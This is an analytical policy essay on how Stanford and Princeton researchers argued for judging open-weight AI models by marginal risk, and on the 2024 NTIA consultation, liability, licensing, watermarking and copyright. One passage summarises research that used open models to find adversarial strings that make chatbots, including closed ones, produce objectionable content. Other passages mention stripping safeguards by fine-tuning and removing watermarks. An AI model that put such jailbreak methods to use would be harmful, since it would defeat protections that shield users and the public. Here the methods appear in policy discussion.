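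The main objection to this approach is that nobody can reverse an open release. If the evidence appears only after people have begun to misuse a model, it is too late to keep the model from them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that they are safe.

Even in the researchers' strongest case, the evidence came only after the model had spread. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and Thiel and colleagues published their study of CSAM ten months later. It was the only one of the seven studies to cover every step. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, the first clear evidence might be an attack.

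Kapoor and colleagues included the irreversibility of open release among their five properties. Their replies to the objection this raises are spread across their writings. One is that a finding of low risk today is provisional. In their blog post, they wrote that it should not count as "absolute evidence" that risks will not arise later, as models improve and assumptions fail. Analysts would therefore have to repeat the assessment for more capable models.

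They also argued that governments could reduce many risks without controlling the weights. For example, a better spam filter works against scammers whichever model they use, and a government can pay for it after the model's release. This argument is strong for phishing but weaker for NCII, because the researchers themselves thought good defences against it were hard to find. It is also weaker for any attack that could do enormous damage before defences improved.

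The researchers also wanted to get the evidence sooner. The signatories of the joint comment asked the government to fund research on the risks of both open and closed models, and to consider requiring developers to disclose more. Kapoor and colleagues added that this research should be independent of the developers' interests. In the meantime, they wanted policymakers to impose heavy burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification, because the burdens could deprive society of the benefits of open models.

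Tests can provide evidence of marginal risk before any harm occurs. RAND and OpenAI had tested whether language models helped people find dangerous information, and a developer can run the same kind of experiment before it publishes a model's weights. Requiring developers to do so would answer much of the objection. The Stanford and Princeton researchers had asked for something close to this in their June 2023 filing, but they did not repeat the request in the 2024 comment.

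Testing before release would still leave the question of how much added risk is too much. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. But the report also warned of a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. To avoid this, companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, and the Stanford and Princeton framework sets no such limit.

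*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biology laboratory knowledge that OpenAI ran before it released an open model in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. One more open model at that level adds little to what people could already use, even though the level is close to an expert's.

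The framework offers some protection against small increases in risk adding up, if analysts follow it literally. In the second and third steps, they describe the world without any open models, so they should not include earlier open releases in the baseline. But they would still count closed models, which also improve every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the warning about small increases adding up, and noted that it is hard to estimate how a model will change the risk once people start using it.

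In 2024 the researchers called for comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, but most evaluations still do not do this systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework proposes using marginal risk to decide how thoroughly to test a model before release. A model that only matches what is cheap and available elsewhere would add little risk, while one that surpassed the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release.

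## Which proposed rules did the researchers warn against?

Bommasani and colleagues published their brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, on 13 December 2023. The same ten authors published an article with the same title in *Science* on 11 October 2024. NTIA released its report on open weights on 30 July 2024, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024). The brief could have shaped that report, which cites it, but the *Science* article came out more than ten weeks too late to do so.

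NTIA also had an early chance to hear from the researchers in person. In the week they released the brief, one of them spoke at the event where NTIA began its consultation, as they mentioned in their blog post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*

### What the brief argued and what the article kept

In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a rule meant for all foundation models can burden open developers more than closed ones, even if its text never mentions openness. Such a rule may require control over how people use a model after release, which open developers don't have. Open developers are also more likely to be short of money than the largest AI companies, most of which keep their weights private, so a fixed cost such as an audit hurts them more. Meta, a wealthy open developer, is an obvious exception.

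They applied this argument to licences for developers, liability for harm that users cause, requirements to mark AI-generated content, and copyright liability for training data. The researchers gave licensing the least attention. They listed it among the proposals likely to damage open developers, but argued against it in a single sentence, with links to two earlier pieces that some of them had written.

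The researchers wanted policymakers to consult developers of open models and consider their interests before imposing liability or strict marking requirements. They did not ask governments to exempt open models from regulation.

In the abstract of the three-page *Science* article, Bommasani and colleagues repeated the brief's central argument that most proposals do not name open models but may affect open and closed ones unevenly. A summary of the article on AcaWiki, a site for summaries of academic papers, also lists liability for users' content, watermarking and the mismatch between licensing and the documented harms, all of which were in the brief.

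The 2024 abstract is a little more cautious than the 2023 brief. In 2023 the researchers wrote that open models "provide significant benefits" and that several proposals were "likely to" disproportionately damage open developers. In 2024 they wrote that open models "can benefit society" and that proposals "may" damage the innovation around these models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 as their example of an open model.

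In Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024), an interview about the article, Bommasani said there was more evidence than a few months earlier that AI worsened voice-cloning scams, though it was unclear how well existing defences would work. Bommasani had seen nothing about biological weapons that materially strengthened the case against open models, but noted that OpenAI had just released a more capable model, o1.

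### One duty applied to two companies

Suppose a law requires developers to prevent people from using their models for voice-cloning scams. In these scams, a caller imitates someone's relative, using a voice copied from a few seconds of social media audio, and asks for money.

The first company offers voice cloning through a website. Customers sign up with a credit card, and the company can ask them to prove that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. Every request runs on the company's machines, so it can refuse suspicious ones and record which account made each clip. If police find a recording from a scam, the company can trace it to a customer and close the account. When fraudsters find a way around its checks, it can update the software for everyone at once. Some fraudsters will still get through, perhaps with stolen cards. Bommasani and colleagues wrote only that such measures offer some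 deterrence, and that nobody yet knew whether closed developers could prevent these scams.

The second company has published the weights of an equally good model. Before doing so, it tested the model, wrote a licence that forbids fraud, and supplied code that adds an inaudible mark to each recording. A fraudster downloads the model, deletes the marking code and ignores the licence. The company never receives the fraudster's requests, so it can't refuse them, and it has no account to close. It may learn of the scam from a newspaper, and if it then releases a safer version, the fraudster can keep using the old one.

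The law has the same wording for both companies, but its effect on the second depends on how strict the duty is. If that company must stop the fraud or pay for it, it can only be safe by keeping the weights private. If it must take reasonable precautions, it can test the model before release and withhold it if it does badly.

The researchers' warnings about liability varied in strength. In their blog post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, they wrote that liability for downstream harm and rules on marking content would lead to "a de facto ban" on open models. In the brief, they wrote that liability "could chill" open development. The brief's wording is easier to defend, because only the strictest version of such rules would lead to a ban.

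### Liability for what users do

The researchers' example of a liability proposal was the framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023. The researchers called it the "U.S. AI Act", but it was only an outline for a law. The text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023), would let an oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies when their "models and systems" breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that the law recognises. It leaves open whether a developer must pay when a stranger has altered the model first. The researchers were therefore warning about one way that Congress might fill in the outline.

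Closed developers were better placed to accept liability. Bommasani and colleagues noted that some already protected their customers against copyright claims, which is a reasonable promise for a company that controls how its model is used.

The best case for making developers pay for the harm their models cause comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor. Under negligence law, victims must show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, which in practice means identifying an established precaution that it skipped and that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that this standard is too weak for advanced AI because the established precautions may not work. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for foreseeable harm however careful it was, just as the owner of a pet tiger pays when it bites a neighbour. Developers know their models better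 than any regulator, and if they expect to pay for the damage, they will hold back a model that is likely to do more harm than good.

If Weil is right, an unequal burden on open developers may be a good thing. A company that publishes weights gives up the ability to stop misuse, so it should consider the likely harm before it publishes. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) similarly complain in *Untangling AI Openness* that open release lets companies distance themselves from misuse and leaves the public to bear the harm.

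The researchers' account of the benefits of openness suggests the reply that a developer forced to pay for all of the harm from its open models will withhold some that would have done more good than harm. Hospitals, scientists and small firms gain from an open model without paying its developer, so the developer collects only a small part of the benefit. Weil expects customers to share the cost of liability through higher prices, but a developer cannot pass on that cost through prices if it gives its weights away.

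This is one reason to prefer negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends it partly because it lets courts take better account of benefits to other people. But negligence could burden open developers more than closed ones. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a developer can always protect a closed model more thoroughly than an open one. A jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care might therefore count an open release against it.

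In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) opposes exempting open developers from liability. Choi compares the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that people who give something away must still take due care. The Stanford and Princeton researchers had not asked for immunity, and they could accept Choi's position if due care meant precautions that an open developer can take before release.

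Ramakrishnan also expects any kind of liability to discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, a drawback that matters to researchers who wanted developers to be more transparent. As a remedy, Ramakrishnan proposes robust regulation before harm occurs, in which the government or neutral experts check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

### California's attempt to allow for open models

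California came closer than Congress to passing the kind of law the researchers had warned about. On 29 August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest models. In Tech Brew's *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI* (2024), Bommasani cited the bill as an example of how legislation can burden open models more than closed ones without distinguishing between them.

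The dispute centred on a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the requirement covered every model derived from the original, and that developers have no control over copies once someone has downloaded them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI but not an author of the brief, argued that people who build on open models would avoid any model its developer might have to disable.

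Amendments to the bill then limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". A California Assembly analysis said open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. It added that the bill applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which excluded almost all small developers.

The amendments show that legislators can remove an impossible duty without abandoning a bill. However, the amended bill would not have required anyone to be able to shut down copies of an open model that were already in circulation. Other burdens remained, and Fenwick noted that the bill still focused on developers' liability rather than on the products people build with the models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, twelve days before the *Science* article appeared.

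The European Union handled the problem differently. Bommasani told Tech Brew that its AI Act largely exempts open models from transparency duties that apply to closed ones, but that significant obligations apply to any model that poses "systemic risk", open or not. He called this "an interesting approach". The brief can't have influenced the Act, because EU negotiators had reached their deal a few days before the brief came out. Open Future, a European group that favours openness, noted at the time that the deal avoided both licensing and liability for downstream harm.

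### Licences for the largest models

A licence is hard on open developers mainly because of its conditions, such as the incident reports in the senators' framework. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) argued that licensing would burden small organisations in general. A licensing system would need a dedicated agency, rules on who qualifies and standards for testing models, all of which would take months or years to set up. The cost of complying would fall hardest on organisations with the least money, and might prevent useful safety research. Bommasani, Liang and Ho co-wrote the paper, which was one of the two pieces the brief linked to.

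In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a government could not enforce licences for long. Criminals would train models without a licence, so officials would have to monitor the data centres used for training. That gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 384 chips 60 days. At the hourly prices Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they put the actual cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They concluded that licensing would gain governments a few years at most.

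The researchers also argued that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies. A licensing rule could be unenforceable and still reshape the market if honest companies obeyed it and criminals did not. But it would then still restrain large companies, which have a lot to lose and are the developers most likely to release a powerful open model. A few years' delay could also be worthwhile if it gave defenders time to prepare.

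The brief pointed out that the image generators behind the best-documented harm take far less computing power to train than the models that would need a licence. This is a good objection to licensing as a remedy for abusive sexual images. But licensing's leading advocate, Sam Altman, wanted it as a check on the most powerful models, whose worst harms might not have happened yet. Brookings quoted his call for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

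For such harms, the researchers relied on the lack of evidence that open models add much risk. In their blog post, they called for investment in early warning indicators of future risks, but they didn't say what a government should do if an indicator showed danger after the weights were public. A licence would at least require someone to check a model before its release. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops industry guidelines, advised against open release of the most capable models.

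Licensing also has sceptics outside the debate about openness. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examined approval rules like those for new medicines and found several reasons to think they would fit advanced AI poorly if applied simplistically. Weil prefers liability, but would consider requiring such approval as a backstop if small accidents were unlikely to give warning of large ones.

Later proposals in Congress explicitly mentioned open models. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which opposes these proposals, developers could openly release advanced models only under a licence reserved for low-risk models.

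### Marking AI-generated content

By December 2023, several governments wanted people to be able to recognise AI-generated content. Bommasani and colleagues found this aim in President Biden's executive order, voluntary codes from Canada and the G7, and Chinese regulations. One method is watermarking. For text, the software that runs a model can favour certain words in a pattern that a detector can find but a reader won't notice.

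A company that serves its model through an interface can add a watermark to all of the model's output, but people who run the weights themselves choose their own software and can leave the watermark out. The researchers added that existing watermarks for language models did not survive fine-tuning. A developer that releases its model's weights therefore cannot guarantee that text from the model carries a watermark.

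Closed developers would have had difficulties too. Guha and colleagues doubted that watermarking text was technically feasible yet. The senators' proposal was also narrower than the brief might suggest. Under the text in AGORA, "A.I. system providers" would have had to watermark deepfakes or use some other technical means to disclose that AI had made them. If "providers" meant companies that run apps, the company behind a face-swapping app could have complied even if it had built the app on an open model, and the model's developer might not have had to do anything.

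A watermarking rule could be useful even if some people evaded it, since many who make fake images with an ordinary app will never try to remove the mark. It would do little against a determined liar, who can switch to an open model and turn the watermark off. The researchers preferred to track the origin of trustworthy content, for instance by having a newspaper attach a verifiable record to its photographs. This requires cooperation only from people acting in good faith, but it does not identify fakes, because many genuine photographs would also lack a record.

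### Copyright and open training data

The fourth problem came from existing copyright law. Courts had not settled whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that publishing training data makes a developer easier to sue. Artists had sued Stability AI, for example, over its use of public datasets that allegedly contained their work. A developer that used the same images but kept its data secret would face less risk of a lawsuit.

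Publishing weights doesn't cause this problem by itself, and Meta released Llama 2 without disclosing its data. But developers that release their data often release their weights too. Of the ten major developers in the researchers' 2023 transparency index, only two had released their data, and both had also released their models openly.

The researchers were willing to consider a new requirement that developers disclose their training data. They wrote that this could help in some cases because it would remove the advantage of secrecy. The senators had also wanted developers to disclose essential information about their data. Such a rule would require the most from secretive developers, including most of the large closed ones.

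The researchers also warned legislators who write rules specifically for open models that if a law depends only on whether the weights are public, a hostile group could use published data and code to train a similar model itself. The researchers are right, but training costs far more than downloading, which would deter most individual wrongdoers.

### Acting downstream of the model

Bommasani and colleagues thought some interventions would work better at "choke points" downstream of the model. These are places a wrongdoer has to pass through after getting the model's help, or services they depend on.

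| Misuse | What the wrongdoer still needs | Where to act |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | An audience | Social media and other online platforms |
| Biological weapons | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Laboratories and companies that sell genetic sequences |
| Phishing | An email that arrives and malware that runs | Email services, browsers and operating systems |
| Sexual images of real people | Suitable models and ways to share the results | Model-sharing sites and social media |

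The approach works best where a wrongdoer has no way around it. A propagandist can generate a million posts at home, but they have no effect until people see them. Biological weapons also require physical steps that no language model can take. Guha and colleagues argued that governments might reduce this danger more readily by regulating laboratories more strictly, because users can strip the safeguards from closed models too. The executive order already aimed to improve screening of customers who buy genetic sequences. But screening protects people only if nearly every seller does it, and one failure could be catastrophic.

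For sexual images, the researchers' example was CivitAI, a site where people share image generators. According to *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, the site had let users offer rewards for the best model for making pornography of a particular real person. A government could ban such rewards without regulating the developer of the original model. In the blog post, the researchers thought choke points like this were "likely to be a more effective target". The brief, from the same week, called it an open question whether acting against such platforms would work better. It might not, since someone who already has a model can avoid public platforms.

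The researchers identified the choke points but did not write rules for them, such as what a model-sharing site must check or who should pay for the checks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) offers some options for regulating people who modify models. Governments could clarify how tort law applies to them, or encourage model-sharing sites to adopt guidance for developers who get models there. Voluntary guidance costs little, but a site that profits from abuse has little reason to follow it.

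Legislators can regulate developers and also target harmful uses downstream. The senators' framework combined liability for AI companies with direct bans on deepfake pornography of real people and on using AI to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In October 2024, Bommasani expected a similar combination of transparency duties for all foundation models and separate measures against specific harms, including deepfake pornography and CSAM.

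Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest case for the downstream approach. Bommasani told Tech Brew that the amount online had grown about tenfold in 12 to 18 months, according to Internet Watch Foundation figures, and that much of the AI-generated material came from open models. Police capacity to find the real victims among the fakes would not grow tenfold to match. In the brief, the researchers had suggested that organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children might need more resources. Taxpayers and donors would then fund much of the defence, and the developer that released the model would owe nothing.

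## What did the researchers ask the Commerce Department to do?

The researchers' most direct attempt to influence federal policy was a joint comment that 21 people signed and sent to NTIA on 27 March 2024. They were answering questions that President Biden had told the Commerce Department to ask the public.

### The president's request for a report

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered many aspects of AI. In section 4.6, he asked the Commerce Department for advice on the release of model weights, but did not restrict it. The department had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send him a report (Federal Register, 2023). Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was responsible for this work and had to consult the Secretary of State.

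The report was to cover dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. Under the order, a dual-use model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

Biden wrote that open weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the removal of safeguards as his example of a risk. He wanted NTIA to ask about the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits to research, including AI safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both. Section 4.6 did not call for a comparison between open and closed models.

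NTIA had to write a report "based on input from the process" and include policy recommendations. Public comments therefore had an official purpose, but NTIA did not have to respond to any particular comment.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code reposted by CustomsMobile. Later that month he told officials to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register (2025)). By then NTIA's report had been public for almost six months.

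### What NTIA asked the public

On 21 February, NTIA (2024) announced its request for comment. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) five days later, and comments were due by 27 March. NTIA asked nine numbered questions, or 52 in total counting sub-questions.

NTIA asked whether governments or criminals could use open weights in new ways to threaten infrastructure, public health, human rights or democracy. It asked which risks were most severe, which were most likely, and whether they changed when a developer also released its code or training data. It also asked about the benefits for competition, scientific research, education, safety and national security.

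On regulation, NTIA asked whether the government should support or restrict the availability of weights, and whether particular people should not have access to them. It asked whether sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that do not meet safety standards, and whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public. It also asked whether computing power was a useful long-term measure of risk. The executive order had used a cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

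Several questions already compared open models with the alternatives:

- Question 2 asked how the risks of open weights "compare to the risks associated with non-public model weights".
- On security, NTIA asked, "How do these risks compare to those associated with closed models?"
- It then asked for the same comparison with "other types of software systems and information resources".
- Question 3 asked for the benefits of open weights "as compared to fully closed models".

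Together, these questions cover both comparisons in the researchers' definition of marginal risk, though NTIA did not use the term. NTIA can't have taken the idea from the joint comment or from the published version of the researchers' paper on societal impact, which came out the day after the notice.

NTIA could have taken the idea from the December 2023 brief. Its notice cites the brief twice, but for the points that open models allow more experts to scrutinise them and that openness comes in degrees. The notice also cites the 2021 Stanford report on foundation models when it defines the term. These citations are good evidence that NTIA staff knew the researchers' work by February, but they don't show where the comparison came from. NTIA may have thought of it independently, since it had to advise on whether to treat open models differently and so had an obvious reason to ask how they differ.

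### The requests

The joint comment, which Stanford HAI (2024) published, was one of 332 written comments that NTIA received. It is five pages long, plus a page of names, and has 13 numbered points. After an introduction, points 2 to 6 cover risk, points 7 to 12 cover benefits, and point 13 covers the burden of regulation.

NTIA had asked commenters to give the number of each question they were answering. The researchers had done so in their June 2023 comment on AI accountability, also published by Stanford HAI (2023), but this time they used their own order and did not answer many of the questions. For example, they did not estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, or say what hosting sites should do, how to work with other countries, or whether 10<sup>26</sup> operations was a sensible cutoff.

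Their practical requests were these:

| Request | Who would have to act | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the marginal risk of open models | Federal agencies | Which agencies, and which models |
| Fund research on the risks of open and closed models | Government funding agencies | How much money |
| Use marginal-risk assessments in procurement | Agencies that buy AI | Whether a bad result should stop a purchase |
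| Consider disclosure requirements | Policymakers, then developers | What developers would have to disclose |
| Strengthen downstream defences and trace how people use models | Not stated | Who would do it, and who would pay |
| Avoid heavier burdens on open developers than on rich closed ones | Anyone who writes AI rules | How to weigh the burden against a rule's benefits |

NTIA did not have the power to fulfil the first three requests as worded. The signatories wanted it to put marginal risk at the centre of its report "by directing government agencies" to carry out assessments. NTIA advises the president and had no authority under section 4.6 to give other agencies orders. It could only recommend that the president or the agencies do these things.

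The request about procurement is the hardest to interpret. If a federal agency buys a product built on an open model, the weights are already public, so the purchase gives criminals nothing new. The request makes more sense as an incentive, though the signatories did not spell this out. If agencies refused to buy products without an assessment of the underlying model, developers who wanted federal customers would have a reason to produce one, perhaps before release.

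They asked for research on closed models as well as open ones because measuring the difference between the two requires studying both. They also thought the government should track the market more closely. They were tentative about disclosure, writing that policymakers "should also consider" it, with information going to both the government and the public. This was milder than the mandatory pre-release testing that some of them had wanted in June 2023.

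A disclosure rule would burden open developers too, but they could comply with it. A small laboratory can describe its training data and tests without knowing who has downloaded its model. But in point 13 the signatories repeated the brief's warning that holding developers liable for what those people do could "chill" open development. They left out the brief's arguments about licensing, watermarks and copyright, and added a warning that rules that burden open developers more heavily than closed ones would probably concentrate economic power in a few closed companies.

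They did not ask NTIA to exempt open models from regulation or to rule out restricting weights in the future.

### Why they advised against a decisive recommendation

In point 4 the signatories told NTIA there was "limited available evidence at present" for a decisive recommendation on the risks of open models. They said anyone who claimed that these risks were unique, or especially hard to reduce, had to show how open models differed from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. They also thought policymakers had given some risks disproportionate attention despite little evidence for them. They didn't name these risks in the comment, but in the paper Kapoor and colleagues had identified biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as the main sources of opposition to open models.

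They made exceptions for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), based on different kinds of evidence. For CSAM, they relied on the 2023 study by David Thiel and colleagues, the only study they had judged complete. Thiel's team had pointed out that once realistic fakes are common, someone caught with images of a real child can claim that a computer made them. The law on computer-generated material was also uncertain.

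The signatories had no complete study of NCII. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed one study, by Lakatos, which showed that websites offering such images had tens of millions of visitors and that open models were driving the growth of services that make them. The signatories filled its gaps with their own preliminary assessment, so by their own standard the case on NCII was weaker than the case on CSAM. They could accept it because people had already used open models to harm identifiable victims, whereas the evidence on biological weapons concerned what someone might do.

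The researchers wrote only that non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "may be" the most severe and likely marginal risks, answering one of NTIA's questions in almost the same words. They noted that some notable cases of NCII involved closed models, and added in a footnote that new studies were coming out nearly every week.

Both exceptions also involved image generators much smaller than the models the executive order had assigned NTIA to study. NTIA had said it was interested in models outside the order's definition and had asked whether it should look at them. The signatories didn't address that question, although they could have used their best evidence to argue for including smaller models, since a report limited to the largest ones would miss the harm they considered best established.

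Developers could already publish weights without permission, so if NTIA followed the advice not to decide, they could keep doing so. This suited people who favoured openness, although the same lack of evidence meant that NTIA could not declare open models safe. The president had asked for recommendations, so NTIA could hardly reply that nobody knew enough. The signatories suggested it recommend in the meantime that the government pay for better evidence and collect some itself.

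### Claims about benefits, and what they conceded

Points 7 to 12 contain almost no requests. The signatories claimed that open weights bring benefits that closed models cannot, including innovation, competition, transparency and safety research, and that restricting weights would reduce these benefits. Most of these claims, along with their qualifications, came from the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

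On safety research, the signatories wrote in point 9 that open models might help to reduce "the very same risks that their skeptics decry". NTIA had seen a danger in some of the same evidence. The paper's list of research made possible by open models includes a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, among them Zico Kolter, who spoke at the September workshop. They had used open models to find strings of text that make a chatbot produce objectionable content, and the same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Kapoor and colleagues counted this as a benefit, since developers can fix only the weaknesses they know about. In its request for comment, NTIA cited the study as support for the view that open models help people attack closed ones. Both readings are fair, and which matters more depends on whether developers can fix such weaknesses faster than criminals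 can exploit them.

The signatories repeated the paper's concession that open weights would do little about the concentrated market for chips and computing power. A start-up that downloads a model still has to buy or rent chips to run it, so much of the money may go to the same suppliers. The signatories therefore claimed only that open models promote competition "in some layers" of the industry.

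The researchers also acknowledged that open weights have limited benefits for variety, transparency and some safety research. These concessions make the comment more credible, but they weaken the case for a policy based only on whether weights are available.

The signatories demanded stronger evidence for the risks of open models than for the benefits. In the introduction, they asked the Commerce Department to "amplify" the benefits and "further assess" the risks. In point 13, they wrote that open models were on track to become a cornerstone of the US digital economy, but supported this with a Harvard Business School paper on the value of open-source software, which is a different product. A month earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had been more cautious, writing that the supposed benefits might not appear if people chose models for their quality rather than their openness. They had also asked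 competition regulators to measure the benefits. The comment to NTIA left out that request, although NTIA was part of the Commerce Department, which had an interest in the answer.

### Who signed

The comment ends with 21 names, listed alphabetically by first name without job titles or employers. Sixteen of the signatories had also co-written the February paper, which lists their affiliations.

| Kind of signatory | Names |
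|---|---|
| Stanford | Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho, Kevin Klyman, Rohini Kosoglu, Percy Liang, Caroline Meinhardt, Marietje Schaake, Daniel Zhang |
| Princeton | Peter Henderson, Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar, Arvind Narayanan |
| Other universities and research institutes | Seth Lazar, Shayne Longpre, Alondra Nelson, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Dawn Song |
| Organisations that build or promote open models or software | Stella Biderman (EleutherAI), Stefano Maffulli (Open Source Initiative), Victor Storchan (Mozilla AI) |
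| Non-profit that tests AI systems | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |

Most were academics, in fields including computer science, law and philosophy. A few had experience in government. Nelson had run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for part of 2022, Kosoglu had been a policy adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris, and Schaake had sat in the European Parliament. Three of the 21 worked for organisations with a stake in openness, and none worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

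The signatories said in a footnote that they were writing in their personal capacities and that their recommendations did not necessarily reflect their employers' views, so the comment was not the official position of Stanford or Princeton. The distinction was useful for some signatories because their organisations sent NTIA their own comments. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, these organisations included EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative.

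However, readers could easily miss the distinction. The Open Source Initiative described the signatories as researchers from Stanford and Princeton, although its own director also signed. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), the web page that presents the comment, lists the authors as "Researchers from Stanford HAI" and refers to Princeton and the rest only as "other institutions".

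## Who else made the same case, and who opposed it?

Companies, civil liberties groups and a second group of experts also made the joint comment's marginal-risk argument to NTIA. They often cited the researchers' paper, and several had a colleague who had helped write it. Other commenters thought NTIA should worry more about releases that nobody could undo.

NTIA counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative put the number at 362 without saying how it counted. It also summarised 31 comments that it called "compelling", most of them favourable to open weights, so its list does not reliably show the balance of opinion.

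### What NTIA heard before the deadline

NTIA's staff talked to interested groups before publishing their questions. In February 2024 they held a listening session with non-profits, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024). The Initiative took part, and its director, Stefano Maffulli, co-wrote the paper on societal impact with 24 others.

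In a speech on 22 March, Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, publicly adopted the idea. He said NTIA had already learned to concentrate on "marginal or differential" risks and benefits. He wanted to compare the risks of open-weight models with those of closed models and of widely available information, much as the researchers did. The joint comment is dated five days later, so he can't have taken the idea from it. He could have taken it from the December brief or the February paper, but NTIA had also asked for these comparisons in its own questions.

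Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, quoted the speech and credited NTIA with focusing on marginal risk. New America is a Washington think tank. They also cited the Stanford and Princeton paper, but for the benefits of openness. They found one clear case of marginal risk, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and relied on the same study by David Thiel and colleagues that the Stanford and Princeton researchers had judged complete.

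Trivedi and Meysenburg also wanted one set of basic requirements for all foundation models, because people would keep disagreeing about which ones count as open. Even if worded the same for everyone, such requirements could be harder for open developers to meet, a problem the researchers had described in their December brief.

On 25 March, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, prepared their letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The organisations ranged from the National Fair Housing Alliance to R Street, a think tank that favours limited government. The signatories asked for policy based on "clear evidence of marginal risks" and cited the researchers' paper to explain the term. For example,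 they wanted officials to compare disinformation made with open models to what people could already make with Photoshop or DALL-E 3, OpenAI's closed image generator. Four of the letter's 16 footnotes cite work by the Stanford and Princeton researchers.

The letter also made two points that the joint comment did not. One was that the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science should help decide on any controls, along with those responsible for national security. A Commerce Department official had said in December 2023 that his team was discussing controls on large language models, and the signatories feared broad export controls on weights.

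The other was constitutional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The signatories of the civil society letter thought courts might treat model weights the same way. But a court might give weights less protection, because nobody can read ideas directly from billions of them as programmers can from source code. The signatories also cited a similar ruling on encryption software, but noted that the court had later withdrawn it.

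### How other commenters used the idea

CDT (2024) sent a comment two days after the letter. It organised its discussion of risks around marginal risk, credited the paper, and took its three categories of benefits from the December brief. It added a comparison with smaller models that carry similar risks but would be much harder to control. If a small model is enough for some misuse, restricting only the largest ones would do little to prevent it.

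CDT concluded that nobody had yet made an adequate case that open models posed a substantial marginal risk. But it was more careful than many advocates in comparing them to open-source software. When a developer fixes ordinary software, users usually want the fix. When someone finds a dangerous ability in an open model, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old one.

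Some of CDT's evidence for openness is a good argument for open data but a weaker one for open weights. CDT noted that researchers had found CSAM in LAION, a dataset used to train both open and closed models, only because the dataset was public. But a developer can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data secret.

Meta (2024) told NTIA to apply a "marginal risk analysis" and cited the paper for it. Like the researchers, it used phishing as an example, and it wanted defences such as multifactor authentication instead of restrictions on models. But Meta also argued that open models are generally safer than closed ones, which the researchers had not claimed.

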